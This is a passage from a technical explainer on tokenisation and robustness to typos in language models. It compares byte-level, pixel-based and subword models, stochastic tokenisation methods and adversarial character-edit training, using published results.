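Newer designs avoid fixed groups by placing boundaries according to the text. The Byte Latent Transformer (BLT), which Meta researchers introduced in 2024, starts a new group, called a patch, wherever the next byte is hard to predict. It works in five steps:

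1. A small language model reads the bytes and assigns a probability p to each possible next byte.
2. The program computes the entropy of these probabilities, H = −Σ p log₂ p, and starts a new patch if H exceeds a threshold.
3. A small encoder combines the bytes of each patch into one vector.
4. A large transformer, which does most of the computation, processes the patch vectors.
5. A small decoder turns the results back into predictions for single bytes.

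Suppose that after "doct" the small model gives "o" a probability of 0.95 and "r" 0.05. The entropy is 0.29 bits. If someone types "r" instead, the small model may have no idea what comes next and consider four letters equally likely, which gives 2 bits. With a threshold of 1 bit, the correct word can stay in one patch, but the typo splits into doctr + o. (The numbers are invented.)

A typo can therefore still move a boundary. It does less harm than in a subword tokeniser, because the encoder computes the vector for "doctr" from its letters, whereas a subword model looks up vectors by the ids of the new pieces. However, the typo may also shift boundaries in later words, because the small model's predictions depend on earlier text. A BPE tokeniser that splits at spaces first limits the change to one word, unless the edit adds or removes a space.

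H-Net, which Hwang, Wang and Gu introduced in 2025, learns its boundaries along with the rest of the model. An encoder computes a vector for each byte, and a routing module compares neighbouring vectors:

p = ½ (1 − cos(previous byte, current byte))

A new group starts when p is at least 0.5, which happens when the cosine similarity is zero or negative. As in BLT, a large transformer then processes the groups, and a decoder predicts bytes. The routing rule is still a sharp threshold, so an edit that lowers the cosine from 0.05 to −0.05 creates a new boundary even though p rises only from 0.475 to 0.525.

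*Going Deeper With Memories* (Khadangi, 2026) tests DeepMem, a newer design that returns to fixed groups. DeepMem merges neighbouring positions in pairs, seven times, which turns 2,048 bytes into 16 vectors. It also keeps a separate record from which the original bytes can be recovered exactly, so the vectors don't have to store the spelling. Later layers expand the sequence again to predict the next byte.

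Khadangi compared DeepMem with other byte-level models of about 100 million parameters on noisy versions of HellaSwag, a benchmark in which models choose the most plausible of four continuations. The noise was deleted letters, repeated letters, spaces between letters, all capitals or randomly capitalised letters.

| Model | Clean | Average over five kinds of noise | Margin over guessing kept |
|---|---|---|---|
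| Flat transformer | 28.8% | 27.5% | 66% |
| BLT | 28.8% | 27.8% | 74% |
| DeepMem | 30.3% | 28.7% | 70% |

DeepMem correctly answered about one more noisy question in a hundred than the other two models. But guessing would score 25%, so all three could barely do the task, and the published uncertainty of about 0.4 points per score is large compared with the gaps between them. The last column therefore doesn't reliably rank the models. Without a subword model for comparison, the experiment also can't show whether reading bytes helped.

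### Turning a subword model into a byte model

Training a capable byte-level model from scratch can take trillions of bytes. Bao, Leng and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models*, looked for a cheaper route through distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher. Their student has the structure of H-Net, with the teacher's own transformer as its core. They first trained it in three steps:

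1. The encoder learns to produce, at the last byte of each of the teacher's tokens, that token's vector from the teacher's embedding table.
2. The encoder and the core learn to give the same next-token probabilities as the teacher.
3. The routing module learns to mark the bytes where the teacher's tokens end.

After this stage the student takes bytes as input but still outputs tokens. A second stage replaces the output layer with a byte decoder and trains the model to predict the next byte. The whole process used 125 billion bytes of text, 30 billion of them in the first stage, and ran on a single machine with eight GPUs.

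The order of the steps matters. Without the first step, the score on a test of predicting a passage's last word fell from 70.7 to 31.2. In an experiment with a smaller teacher, doing all three steps at once lowered scores by 7.3 points on average.

Bao and colleagues used the same five kinds of noise on HellaSwag as Khadangi. Nobody had trained these models on noisy text.

| Model | Clean | Average over noise | Margin over guessing kept |
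|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, subwords | 73.8% | 54.1% | 59.7% |
| Student, writes tokens | 72.9% | 53.3% | 59.1% |
| Student, writes bytes | 71.2% | 50.6% | 55.4% |
| Qwen3 4B, subwords | 73.6% | 58.2% | 68.3% |
| Student, writes tokens | 72.5% | 56.3% | 65.8% |
| Student, writes bytes | 69.7% | 48.9% | 53.4% |

None of the four students was more robust overall than its teacher, so access to bytes evidently isn't enough to improve robustness if the rest of the model has learned to imitate a subword model.

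The boundaries are part of the problem. In an example sentence plotted by Bao and colleagues, the student placed them just before the spaces. It probably learned this from the teacher, because most tokens in these vocabularies begin with a space, so the previous token ends just before it. A rule like this makes every letter in "d o c t o r" its own group, and the core receives something much like a subword tokeniser's output.

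The paper tests two remedies. Further training on text without any spaces barely raised the margin kept by the Llama student, from 59.1% to 59.4%. A penalty on boundaries at spaces narrowed the gap between clean and noisy accuracy from 19.6 to 14.5 points, a result the paper describes as nearly noise-invariant. But the gap shrank because clean accuracy fell to 58.5%. Noisy accuracy also fell, from 53.3% to 44.1%, so the penalty made the model worse on every kind of input tested.

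### Can a subword model catch up?

To test whether robustness might come from training on noisy text rather than from the choice of unit, Bao and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama teacher and its students on a noisy version of the HellaSwag training set for ten epochs (full passes through the data). The student that outputs bytes had a newly trained decoder in this test but had not been through the final round of training for the whole model.

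| Input | Subword model, before | Subword model, after | Byte reader, token writer, before | Byte reader, token writer, after | Byte reader and writer, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 73.76 | 71.90 | 72.90 | 73.58 | 70.90 |
| Spaces between letters | 46.62 | 46.59 | 48.78 | 56.07 | 55.64 |
| Deleted letters | 52.03 | 59.32 | 52.30 | 58.30 | 51.74 |
| Repeated letters | 49.05 | 58.55 | 48.74 | 56.38 | 50.57 |
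| Random capitals | 53.76 | 57.61 | 51.77 | 56.40 | 60.70 |
| All capitals | 69.12 | 64.10 | 64.83 | 67.68 | 64.71 |

The models differ most clearly on letter-spaced text. The subword model stayed at 46.59 after ten epochs, while the byte reader that writes tokens rose from 48.78 to 56.07. The student that also writes bytes improved even more, from 32.32 to 55.64.

Bao and colleagues' own figures cast doubt on their claim that the subword model failed because of a "hard bottleneck" in its fixed vocabulary. Qwen3 4B, which also has a fixed subword vocabulary, scored 59.86 on letter-spaced text without any noise training, higher than either fine-tuned byte model. On clean text it scored almost the same as Llama. A tokeniser that splits "d o c t o r" into single letters also preserves all the information in the text. The experiment shows that this Llama model didn't learn to use that information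 under this training, but other subword models may well do so.

On the other four kinds of noise, the fine-tuned subword model averaged 59.9, the byte reader that writes tokens 59.7 and the one that writes bytes 56.9. The subword model did best on deleted and repeated letters, the two kinds that most resemble ordinary typing errors. For these, training on noisy data apparently helped at least as much as changing the unit would have. The byte reader that writes tokens more plausibly has an advantage on clean text, where its score rose slightly while the subword model's fell by almost two points.

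### Reading a picture of the text

A pixel-based language model takes images of text as input instead of character codes. PIXEL, an encoder from 2023, draws the text as a long, narrow image and cuts it into patches. In pretraining, it learns to fill in hidden patches from the visible ones. A developer then adds a small classifier and trains the model on labelled examples.

If the font draws a Cyrillic о and a Latin o identically, a model that reads text as images gets the same input for both, so swapping them can't affect it. In the Chinese benchmark described earlier, images helped general models with look-alike symbols but worsened their results on characters split into visible parts.

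In *Beyond Clean Accuracy*, Tang, Xia and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned PIXEL on 24,000 clean examples per task, then tested it on simulated typing errors. One task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The other, MNLI, was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

| Typo rate | Reviews: BERT | Reviews: RoBERTa | Reviews: PIXEL | MNLI: BERT | MNLI: RoBERTa | MNLI: PIXEL |
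|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.3% | 93.9% | 85.5% | 76.2% | 83.2% | 62.2% |
| 10% | 87.5% | 91.6% | 85.1% | 69.0% | 77.4% | 61.1% |
| 20% | 84.2% | 89.0% | 81.7% | 65.5% | 72.8% | 60.5% |
| 40% | 73.5% | 86.1% | 82.6% | 58.1% | 67.2% | 57.8% |

Typos hurt PIXEL much less than BERT. At the highest typo rate, PIXEL lost 3.5% and 7.2% of its clean accuracy on the two tasks, while BERT lost 20.4% and 23.7%. The typos lengthened BERT's token sequences by almost 30% but shortened PIXEL's patch sequences by about 1%. PIXEL's lower clean accuracy explains only part of the difference, since PIXEL lost about 8% and 15% of its margin over guessing, while BERT lost more than 40% on both tasks.

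Although its decisions were steadier, PIXEL was more accurate than BERT only on film reviews at the 40% typo rate, and RoBERTa, another subword model, was more accurate than both in every test. On a mixture of clean film reviews and reviews with typos at the 40% rate, PIXEL would make fewer mistakes than BERT only if about 43% or more of the reviews had typos, and it would never beat RoBERTa. Tang and colleagues point out that the models differ in design, training data and training method, so the results don't isolate the effect of reading images.

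PIXEL is also harder to train. On MNLI, Tang and colleagues tried six learning rates with ten random seeds each, training for up to ten epochs. All 60 BERT runs succeeded, but only 33 of the PIXEL runs did. Every PIXEL run failed at the lowest and highest rates, and even at good rates one or two of the ten runs failed. With a longer schedule, PIXEL's successful runs typically peaked at epoch 21, compared with epoch 3 for BERT.

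PIXEL also needs more labelled data than BERT. With 2,000 film reviews to learn from, PIXEL reached 65.9% and BERT 89.9%. With 8,000, PIXEL reached 77.9% and BERT 91.9%.

Tang and colleagues reduced the failures by starting from a PIXEL model that had already learned a different language task. With two seeds that had failed before, training on MNLI then succeeded in 19 of 20 runs, compared with 1 of 10 from the original model. Developers using PIXEL should probably do the same, and should check that each run succeeded before deploying the model.

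### What the longer sequences cost

*Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (Gigant, Peng and Quesnelle, 2026) reports that Llama 3's tokeniser averages 4.75 bytes per token on educational web pages. A model that reads bytes without grouping them therefore processes 4.75 times as many positions for the same text. Attention compares pairs of positions, so it makes about 4.75² ≈ 23 times as many comparisons. A context window of 8,192 bytes holds about as much text as 1,700 tokens. Generating text also takes more steps. For example, "doctor" takes six steps, where a subword model may need one.

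Gigant and colleagues wanted to know why subword models also learn more from the same amount of computation. They trained byte-level models with 1.7 billion parameters and imitated the effects of a subword tokeniser one at a time, usually for the first 50,000 steps. They judged the results by how well the models predicted unseen text.

| Imitated effect | Result |
|---|---|
| Four times as much text per training step | Large gain, which lasted after the imitation ended |
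| Marks where each subword starts | Clear gain, part of which lasted |
| Marks where each subword ends | Largest gain from marks while present, but no lasting benefit |
| 70 million extra embedding parameters | Small gain |
| Positions counted in subwords | Gain while present, little lasting benefit |
| Loss averaged per subword | Almost no gain |
| Predicting whole subwords | Worse than predicting bytes |

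The model in the first row added together the embeddings of every four neighbouring bytes, so it processed four times as much text with the same computation. Marks at the end of a subword help because they provide information about the next byte, which is often a space. Marks at the start also help without providing this information, which suggests that word-like units are useful in themselves. These results don't measure robustness to typos, but they explain why BLT and H-Net group their bytes.

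Grouping bytes doesn't always make a model faster. In Khadangi's tests, with inputs of 2,048 bytes, the flat transformer processed 147,000 bytes per second, DeepMem 120,000 and BLT 110,000. At 100 million parameters, the extra machinery evidently took more time than the shorter sequences saved. Grouping should help more with longer inputs and a larger core, where shortening the sequence saves more time. Khadangi also mentions a 2026 successor to BLT designed to generate bytes faster.

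Reading bytes instead of subwords doesn't have to reduce accuracy on clean text. In a comparison of models with about a billion parameters that Bao and colleagues compiled, BLT averaged 62.8% over seven benchmarks and the subword model OLMo 2 averaged 61.9%, although their training differed. Converting an existing subword model is riskier. The byte-writing students lost an average of 2.9 points for Llama and 2.2 for Qwen over eight benchmarks, none of them devoted to mathematics. On the school maths problems in GSM8K, the Qwen teacher solved 84.2% and its byte-writing student only 53.5%. A student that still wrote tokens and got its boundaries from the teacher's tokeniser solved 79.6%, so most of the loss came from writing bytes and doing without the tokeniser's boundaries.

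### When the switch pays

Someone who already runs a good subword model has little reason to convert it just to handle typos better. The students in these experiments became more robust than their teachers only after training on noisy text, and the same training gave a subword model most of the benefit. Letter-spaced text was the exception, but a spacing rule in the cleaning program can often repair it with almost no extra work.

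The case for reading characters is stronger for a small encoder trained from scratch, such as a filter or a search model for short messages. A 200-character message takes little compute to process even as single characters, and CANINE's result suggests a real gain when many letters are wrong. None of these experiments measured a filter's flip rate, so a developer should first train a subword encoder of the same size on the same noisy examples to see whether the character-level one still does better.

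For a large model that writes long answers, the choice of input unit has to be made before pretraining and on other grounds, such as how well each unit covers languages that subword vocabularies split badly. Bytes still put some languages at a disadvantage. Hindi letters take three bytes each, so a flat byte-level model would use about three times as much computation per letter on Hindi as on English, and more than three times as much on attention.

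## Training on many splits of the same text

Stochastic tokenisation keeps a model's subword tokeniser and vocabulary but varies the splits during training. Each time a sentence comes up, a program picks one of its many valid splits at random, so the model may get "doctor" the first time and "do + ct + or" the next. Because the text never changes, the direct aim is segmentation invariance, which means similar output however the text is split. Any benefit for misspelled text needs a separate test. After training, the tokeniser goes back to its standard split, so the model runs as fast as before.

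### Subword regularisation and BPE-dropout

The methods differ in which splits they draw and how often. Kudo proposed an early one, subword regularisation, along with the Unigram tokeniser, which already gives every split t a probability P(t). Training draws t with probability

P(t)^α / Σ P(s)^α

where the sum covers the candidate splits s. The exponent α controls how strongly the draw favours likely splits. In the earlier example, book + s had a probability of 0.00006 and books had 0.00001. If these are the only candidates, α = 1 draws book + s 86% of the time, α = 0.2 draws it 59% of the time, and α = 0 makes the two equally likely. The candidates can be the 64 most probable splits or all of them.

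Kudo tested this on translation, using BLEU, a score out of 100 for how many word sequences a translation shares with a human one. From Vietnamese to English, with 133,000 sentence pairs for training, the score rose from 22.3 to 24.7. From English to Czech, with 15 million pairs, it didn't improve. He also had the finished models translate 64 different splits of each sentence and keep the best-scoring result. From Czech to English, this lowered the score from 28.8 to 25.8 for a model trained on one split per sentence, but only from 29.6 to 29.2 for the model trained on many. The second model was evidently much less sensitive to the split.

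BPE has no probabilities for alternative splits, so *BPE-Dropout* (Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita, 2019) randomises the merges instead. Before each merge, the tokeniser lists the possible merges and drops each with probability p. It applies the highest-ranked merge left, then repeats until none remain after the dropping step. With p = 0 this is ordinary BPE, and with p = 1 every word stays split into single characters. The usual training value is 0.1.

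A dropped merge can come back in the next round, so the method favours splits close to the standard one. The toy merges used earlier allow eleven splits of "doctor". Working through all the possible draws at p = 0.1 gives these shares:

| Split | BPE-dropout | All splits equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| doctor | 72% | 9% |
| do + c + t + or | 9% | 9% |
| do + ct + or | 9% | 9% |
| doct + or | 8% | 9% |
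| The other seven together | 2% | 64% |

Cognetta, Zouhar and Okazaki (2024), in *Distributional Properties of Subword Regularization*, found a similar bias with real vocabularies and reported that a single split of "tokenization" accounted for 97.77% of the samples at p = 0.1. That figure looks too high for the procedure described here. The merge that completes any split fails 10% of the time, so no split should exceed 90%. Hiraoka's *MaxMatch-Dropout* (2022) applies dropout to WordPiece by randomly ignoring pieces that match, and it improved BERT's performance.

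Cognetta and colleagues replaced biased sampling of splits with uniform sampling. For each word, their method keeps the standard split with probability 1 − p and otherwise chooses uniformly from all valid splits. In English-to-German translation, ordinary BPE scored 28.4 BLEU, BPE-dropout 29.4, and uniform sampling 30.2 with p = 0.25. They didn't test these gains for statistical significance, and the gains were less consistent on their largest dataset.

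Kudo, by contrast, had found that drawing evenly from all splits made translation worse. The results probably differ because an even draw over a whole sentence breaks nearly every word into small pieces, while Cognetta and colleagues left at least three quarters of the words alone.

### StochasTok and the splits it misses

Sims, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *StochasTok*, start from the finished split and break tokens in two:

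1. Split the text as usual into n tokens.
2. Pick one token at random. If any pairs of vocabulary pieces spell it, replace it with one of those pairs, also chosen at random.
3. Repeat step 2 until there have been r × n attempts.

The split rate r is 0.1 by default, so the program makes two split attempts in a sentence of 20 tokens. The program needs only the vocabulary, so it works with any tokeniser and any finished model. BPE-dropout needs the list of merges and, according to Sims and colleagues, can produce pieces that the final vocabulary no longer contains.

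A model with 50 million parameters trained with StochasTok reached nearly perfect accuracy after fine-tuning on questions about letters, such as which of four words ends in "ad". Models trained on standard splits or with BPE-dropout did much worse. A model already trained for 30,000 steps on standard splits needed only 2,000 more steps with StochasTok to get the same benefit.

The StochasTok addition experiment is more informative about invariance. A model trained on sums split into single characters solved them almost perfectly in that form but almost never in any other. A model trained with StochasTok solved them in all four forms tested, three of which it hadn't trained on. Training on small pieces alone evidently doesn't make a model invariant to how text is split, so the variety of splits must matter.

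Steger and colleagues point out that StochasTok draws some splits too often and can never draw others. In one of their examples, it can't split "revolution" into re + vol + ution. All three pieces are in the vocabulary, but "revol" and "volution" are not, so no series of two-way splits can produce this result.

Both problems appear with an invented vocabulary of all single letters and the pieces re, rev, vol, ol, ution, lution, olution and revolution. The first step must split revolution into rev + olution, because no other pair spells the word. The second step picks rev or olution to split, with equal probability. Only re + v spells rev, so that split has a probability of one half, while o + lution and ol + ution share the other half because both spell olution.

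| Split into three | StochasTok | Even draw |
|---|---|---|
| re + v + olution | 50% | 25% |
| rev + ol + ution | 25% | 25% |
| rev + o + lution | 25% | 25% |
| re + vol + ution | 0% | 25% |

Steger and colleagues propose two replacements for StochasTok. StochasTok-Uni draws how many times to split each token, with the same probabilities as StochasTok, and then draws uniformly from all splits of that token with the resulting number of pieces. Uniform-K fixes only the number of pieces for the whole text and draws uniformly from all splits with that many pieces, so it can also move the original boundaries. For example, if a tokeniser's standard split is do + ctor, Uniform-K can return doc + tor as long as both pieces are in the vocabulary, while StochasTok can only split do and ctor further.

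Listing every split of a long text would be impossible, but the program only needs to count them. Let N(i, m) be the number of ways to split the text after position i into exactly m pieces. Then

N(i, m) = sum of N(j, m − 1) over every vocabulary piece that runs from i + 1 to j

with N = 1 when no text and no pieces remain, and 0 when only one of the two has run out. The program draws each piece with probability N(j, m − 1) / N(i, m). For "revolution" in three pieces, starting with re leaves two ways to finish and so does starting with rev, so each has a probability of ½. The next draw is again between two equal options, which gives every split the 25% in the table. Steger and colleagues store equivalent counts in a graph.

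These methods all draw splits without using the model's errors, while others use the model's gradient to choose damaging splits.

### Random and worst-case splits after fine-tuning

Steger and colleagues ran their main experiment on Llama 3.2 1B, a small Meta model with ordinary pretraining. They fine-tuned it on 10,000 letter questions like those above, with ten random splits of each. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. The test had 500 questions, with random splits drawn uniformly from all possible splits.

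| Fine-tuning | Split rate in training | Accuracy, standard splits | Change with random splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard splits | 0 | 94.0% | −29.8 points |
| StochasTok | 0.1 | 94.8% | −11.7 points |
| StochasTok-Uni | 0.1 | 94.8% | −8.8 points |
| Uniform-K | 0.1 | 93.8% | −4.8 points |
| StochasTok | 0.5 | 94.8% | −0.5 points |
| Uniform-K | 0.5 | 96.2% | −0.6 points |

Training on random splits removed most of the accuracy loss without noticeably reducing accuracy on standard splits. With 500 questions, differences of one or two points in the third column could be due to chance. Uniform-K did better than StochasTok at the low rate, perhaps partly because the test's evenly drawn splits are more like Uniform-K's training splits than StochasTok's. At a rate of 0.5, the simpler method, StochasTok, did just as well.

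Letter questions are also unusual because a finer split shows the model more of the spelling. With Uniform-K at a rate of 1, the model scored 2.8 points higher on random splits than on standard ones. A task that depends on recognising whole words would probably not benefit from finer splits.

The methods differ more under worst-case splits, which are found by searching for the most harmful split of each question. The accuracy of the model trained on standard splits fell from 94% to 6.1%, far below the 25% expected from guessing. With Uniform-K training, it fell only to 69.6%, but about 30% of questions still had a split that produced a wrong answer. The search doesn't try every split, so true worst-case accuracy could be lower.

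Steger and colleagues also tested whether the benefit came from drawing splits more evenly or from covering more of them. Covering more splits helped in the harder worst-case tests, but drawing more evenly from the same set made no significant difference. A developer who finds Uniform-K too complicated could therefore try StochasTok with three-way splits added, one of the variants that held up better.

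Randomly splitting the examples in a prompt can help a model handle randomly split text, even without any training. Llama 3.1 8B answered letter questions after seeing ten solved examples. When the examples had standard splits, randomly splitting the question lowered accuracy from 83.9% to 70.3%. When StochasTok had split the examples, once per token on average, accuracy fell from 87.7% to 81.8%. On easy science questions, splitting the examples this way raised accuracy on randomly split questions from 71.3% to 74.0%. The method requires an interface that accepts token ids.

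### A bound that leaves out the training method

Steger and colleagues also give a theorem about how far a change of split can move a model's output. For a model with a single layer, they bound the average over inputs of the largest change that k token edits can cause:

γ = √2 × ‖W‖ × (d/(d − 1))² × C₁C₂ × √k

Here W is the embedding table, ‖W‖ is the most it can stretch a vector, d is the number of entries in each embedding vector, and C₁ and C₂ depend on the size of the model's other weights. The proof represents each token as a column of zeros with a single 1. Replacing a token moves the 1, which changes the column by a vector of length √2. Replacing k tokens changes k columns, for a total length of √2 × √k. The embedding table can stretch this by at most ‖W‖, and the rest of the model by at most the remaining factors. Changing four tokens therefore gives a bound twice as large as changing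 one.

The formula doesn't depend on how the training splits were drawn. Two models with the same weight sizes get the same bound, even if one trained on a single split of each text and the other on thousands. Random splitting might lead to smaller weights and so to a smaller bound, but the theorem doesn't show that it does. Experiments have measured a benefit from stochastic training, but nobody has proved it.

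The proof also has a gap, because it assumes that the two token sequences differ in at most k positions, but a new split usually changes the length. If doctor + is + here becomes doct + or + is + here, "is" and "here" move one place to the right, so the sequences differ at every position from the split onward. The proof's version of C₁ contains the number of tokens n, which the theorem leaves out, so the bound should also grow with the length of the text.

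A direct measurement better supports the idea behind the theorem. Steger and colleagues took 1,000 common words, drew 50 splits of each, and compared the model's hidden states for the standard and random splits. Fine-tuning on random splits brought the hidden states closer together, especially in the later layers, while fine-tuning on standard splits did not. They scaled the hidden states to the same length before comparing them, so shorter vectors can't explain the result.

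### Does it help with changed characters?

Training on random splits should help somewhat with typos, because it gives the model more practice with pieces that may be rare in standard splits. For example, the typo "doctro" often becomes doct + ro. In terms of the earlier triangle inequality, the training should reduce the harm from splitting "doctor" into doct + or. It doesn't directly address the step from doct + or to doct + ro, because the training text contains no more typos than before.

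Sims and colleagues left misspellings for future work. Steger and colleagues ran only a small test of them, training two versions of a 50-million-parameter model from scratch, one on standard splits and one with StochasTok at a rate of 0.5. They then gave both versions *TokSuite* questions in standard splits.

| *TokSuite* questions | Trained on standard splits | Trained with StochasTok |
|---|---|---|
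| All | 37.5% | 36.2% |
| Neighbouring-key errors | 29.3% | 41.5% |
| Historical spelling | 35.0% | 50.0% |
| Spelled-out text | 26.7% | 46.7% |
| Contractions | 58.5% | 41.5% |
| Abbreviations | 37.8% | 27.0% |
| Web search queries | 35.1% | 24.3% |

The gain on neighbouring-key errors is the hoped-for result, but the groups are very small. The percentages for these errors are consistent with 12 correct answers out of 41 for the first model and 17 for the second. The loss on contractions is consistent with seven fewer correct answers out of 41, and the loss on abbreviations with four fewer out of 37. These changes are also among the largest in either direction, so some of them are probably due to chance. Over the whole test, the model trained with StochasTok did slightly worse, which is weak evidence against a general benefit for altered text.

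A plausible explanation for the losses on contractions and abbreviations is that a short form like "can't" or "Dr" has few letters to identify it, so the model may rely more on its usual tokens. If training often splits those tokens, the model gets less practice with them. Testing this would require many more questions and a larger model.

When the test questions also had random splits, the model trained with StochasTok scored 35.4% overall, against 29.7% for the other model. This confirms that StochasTok had made the model less sensitive to the split. But the other model scored 37.5% on the same questions with standard splits, which a service receiving ordinary text would use. The evidence doesn't yet justify stochastic training on its own for typos in such a service.

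### Training in English, testing in other languages

Ghosh and Jyothi tried fine-tuning to reduce the losses they had found across languages. They trained a model, apparently Qwen3 8B, on 1,116 science questions in English and tested it on translations of similar questions in all the languages they studied. Some versions of the training data contained 10, 20 or 30 copies of every question.

In the "mixed" version, each group of ten copies had one copy with the standard split, one split into single characters and eight split at random. The "length-bucketed" version replaced the eight random splits with splits of increasing length, from barely longer than the standard one to three times as long. A control version used the standard split for every copy.

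| Training data | Standard splits | Random splits | Single characters | Relative loss, random splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 78.3% | 71.8% | 66.0% | 8.5% |
| Standard split, 1 copy | 79.2% | 72.3% | 66.3% | 9.0% |
| Standard split, 30 copies | 81.2% | 73.7% | 67.9% | 9.4% |
| Mixed, 20 copies | 81.5% | 74.6% | 68.7% | 8.7% |
| Length-bucketed, 30 copies | 81.8% | 74.8% | 69.2% | 8.6% |

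Accuracy improved across languages although the training questions were all in English. However, most of the gain did not come from varying the splits. On random splits, the best version gained 3.0 points over the original model, while the control, trained on 30 identical copies, gained 1.9. Ghosh and Jyothi cite the gain from one copy to ten copies of the standard split as evidence for training on multiple tokenisations, but those ten copies all have the same tokenisation, so the model only trained for longer. It may have learned to answer with a single letter as instructed, which would help in any language.

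Training on different splits added about one point of accuracy on both random splits and single characters, beyond what the copies achieved. In the best version, the relative loss on random splits stayed near its original 8.5%, whereas it grew in the control. The relative loss on single characters fell slightly, from 16.0% to 15.5%. This fine-tuning therefore raised accuracy but made the model hardly any more invariant to how text is split.

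This seems to conflict with the results of Steger and colleagues, who almost eliminated the loss. The amount of training may explain much of the difference. Five passes over one copy of the 1,116 questions, in batches of 64, give fewer than 90 updates. Thirty copies give about 2,600, but with a learning rate of 0.0000025. Steger and colleagues made 1,500 updates at a rate 40 times higher. Their training and test questions also used the same few templates and common English words, so their model had to generalise less. To find out whether invariance can transfer from English, someone would have to repeat the multilingual test with stronger training.

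### How much to split

The table lists the settings that are most useful as starting points.

| Method | What the program needs | Training setting |
|---|---|---|
| Subword regularisation | Unigram probabilities | 64 best splits, α = 0.1 |
| BPE-dropout | Ordered list of merges | p = 0.1 |
| StochasTok | Vocabulary | Split rate 0.1 |
| Uniform-K | Vocabulary and table of counts | Split rate 0.1 to 0.5 |

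A setting of 0.1 means different things in BPE-dropout and StochasTok. Steger and colleagues applied BPE-dropout to a sentence of roughly 20 tokens. At p = 0.1 it made 0.75 extra splits on average, while StochasTok at a rate of 0.1 would attempt about two. Raising p from 0.25 to 0.5 increased the average from 3 extra splits to 22. A developer using BPE-dropout should therefore measure the extra splits per token on real text before choosing p.

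Finer splits also make training take more compute. A split rate of 0.5 can lengthen a text by half, which multiplies the number of comparisons in attention by 1.5² = 2.25. Long examples may no longer fit in the context window, and truncating them discards part of the text. In the letter experiment, a rate of 0.5 had already removed nearly all the loss, so there was little reason to go higher.

For a finished model, the simplest approach is to fine-tune with random splits in the input and standard splits in the answer, so that the model learns to read random splits without learning to produce them. This separation isn't possible during pretraining, because every token is both an input and a prediction target. Drawing a new split each time an example is used gives more variety than storing one altered copy. Leaving some examples in their standard split means the model still trains on the kind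 of input it will mostly receive.

A falling score on ordinary text is the clearest sign of too much splitting. In the small model pretrained at a rate of 0.5, accuracy on easy science questions fell from 37.8% to 33.0%. Sims and colleagues, whose default rate is 0.1, found no such loss on standard benchmarks. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts the next token, rose from 29.8 to 53.1 on standard splits. That increase overstates the damage, because a model trained this way must assign some probability to other splits of the same word. Task accuracy is easier to interpret. Broken words in the model's answers are another sign of too much splitting.

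A developer should track at least three scores during training, on standard splits, on random splits, and on text with real typos. If the score on random splits rises while the score on real typos stays flat, the model is learning to ignore how text is split without getting better at misspellings, and more splitting probably won't help. The developer should also train a control model for the same number of updates on standard splits, since extra training accounted for most of the multilingual gain. For a filter, the developer should compare flip rates on misspelled messages, but there seem to be no published flip rates for filters trained on random splits.

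## Training on changed characters with a consistency loss

Splitting words into tokens at random doesn't change their letters, so a developer who wants a model to read "doctro" as "doctor" can add misspelled words to the training text. The developer then has to choose the misspellings and decide what the model should learn from a clean and a misspelled copy of the same message.

### The worst allowed edit

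Suppose the model should give the right answer whatever typo someone makes. The training problem is then to find the weights that minimise the average, over all training examples, of

max over x′ in A(x) of L( f(enc(x′)), y )

Here y is the correct answer for x, and the loss L is a number that grows as the output gets worse. A(x) is the set of strings within k character edits of x that a reader would take to mean the same as x. Training alternates between searching A(x) for the string with the highest loss and adjusting the weights to lower the loss on that string.

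The search takes a lot of computation even for a short sentence. The sentence "the doctor is here" has 18 characters. With an alphabet of 26 letters and a space, 998 strings are one edit away: 18 deletions, 468 substitutions, 495 insertions and 17 swaps. About half a million are two edits away. Many of these change the meaning, but the program still has to check them.

For image models, this search takes little compute because a gradient shows how the loss would change if each pixel became slightly lighter or darker. The program can then move every pixel a little in the direction that increases the loss. A text model also has a gradient g for its embedding vectors, and moving those vectors by a small amount δ changes the loss by about g · δ. But a character edit can't be made arbitrarily small. It replaces one row of the embedding table with another, which is often too far away for the approximation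 to hold. An edit can also change the number of vectors. If "doctor" is one token and "doctro" is two, δ is undefined.

One shortcut is to add small amounts of noise to the embedding vectors instead of changing the letters. *Small Data, Big Noise* (Cohen, Simai and Shaham, 2026) compared this with training on real character edits. The task was to classify how two words are related, with 1,000 clean training examples.

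| Training | Clean | Letter deleted | Letters swapped | Letter doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.8% | 60.7% | 56.8% | 68.5% |
| Random embedding noise | 89.1% | 61.2% | 57.2% | 69.4% |
| Embedding noise along the gradient | 89.8% | 60.8% | 57.2% | 68.7% |
| The same, plus character edits | 89.6% | 65.1% | 62.8% | 72.5% |

Neither kind of embedding noise raised accuracy on misspelled words by even one point. Cohen and colleagues explain that an edit which breaks a token moves the input much further than this noise does, so the model never trains on anything like such an edit. Training on real character edits raised accuracy by 4 to 6 points. A deleted letter still lowered that model's accuracy by more than 24 points, perhaps because a two-word input offers little context for guessing the intended word.

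### Finding a harmful edit cheaply

The cheapest substitute for the full search is to make a random edit. A more expensive one is to make several, run the model on each and train on the one with the highest loss. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, compared the two on CLIP, a family of models that give pictures and captions comparable vectors. Their method, LEAF, works like this:

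1. Put a space at each of 50 random positions in turn, and keep the position where it does the most harm.
2. Try 50 random characters at that position, and keep the most harmful.
3. Train the model to give the edited caption the vector that the original model gave the clean one.

They then measured accuracy on sorting news items by topic, using a search to choose the most damaging single edit for each item. Training on random edits raised this accuracy by 9.9 points, and training on the worst of 50 candidates raised it by 18.7. Random edits therefore gave about half the benefit with very little searching.

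In a test with a smaller CLIP model, accuracy under the worst edit found was 59.8% after training with LEAF and 60.2% after training with a more thorough search. The thorough search took 118 seconds per batch of 128 captions, compared with 3 seconds for LEAF.

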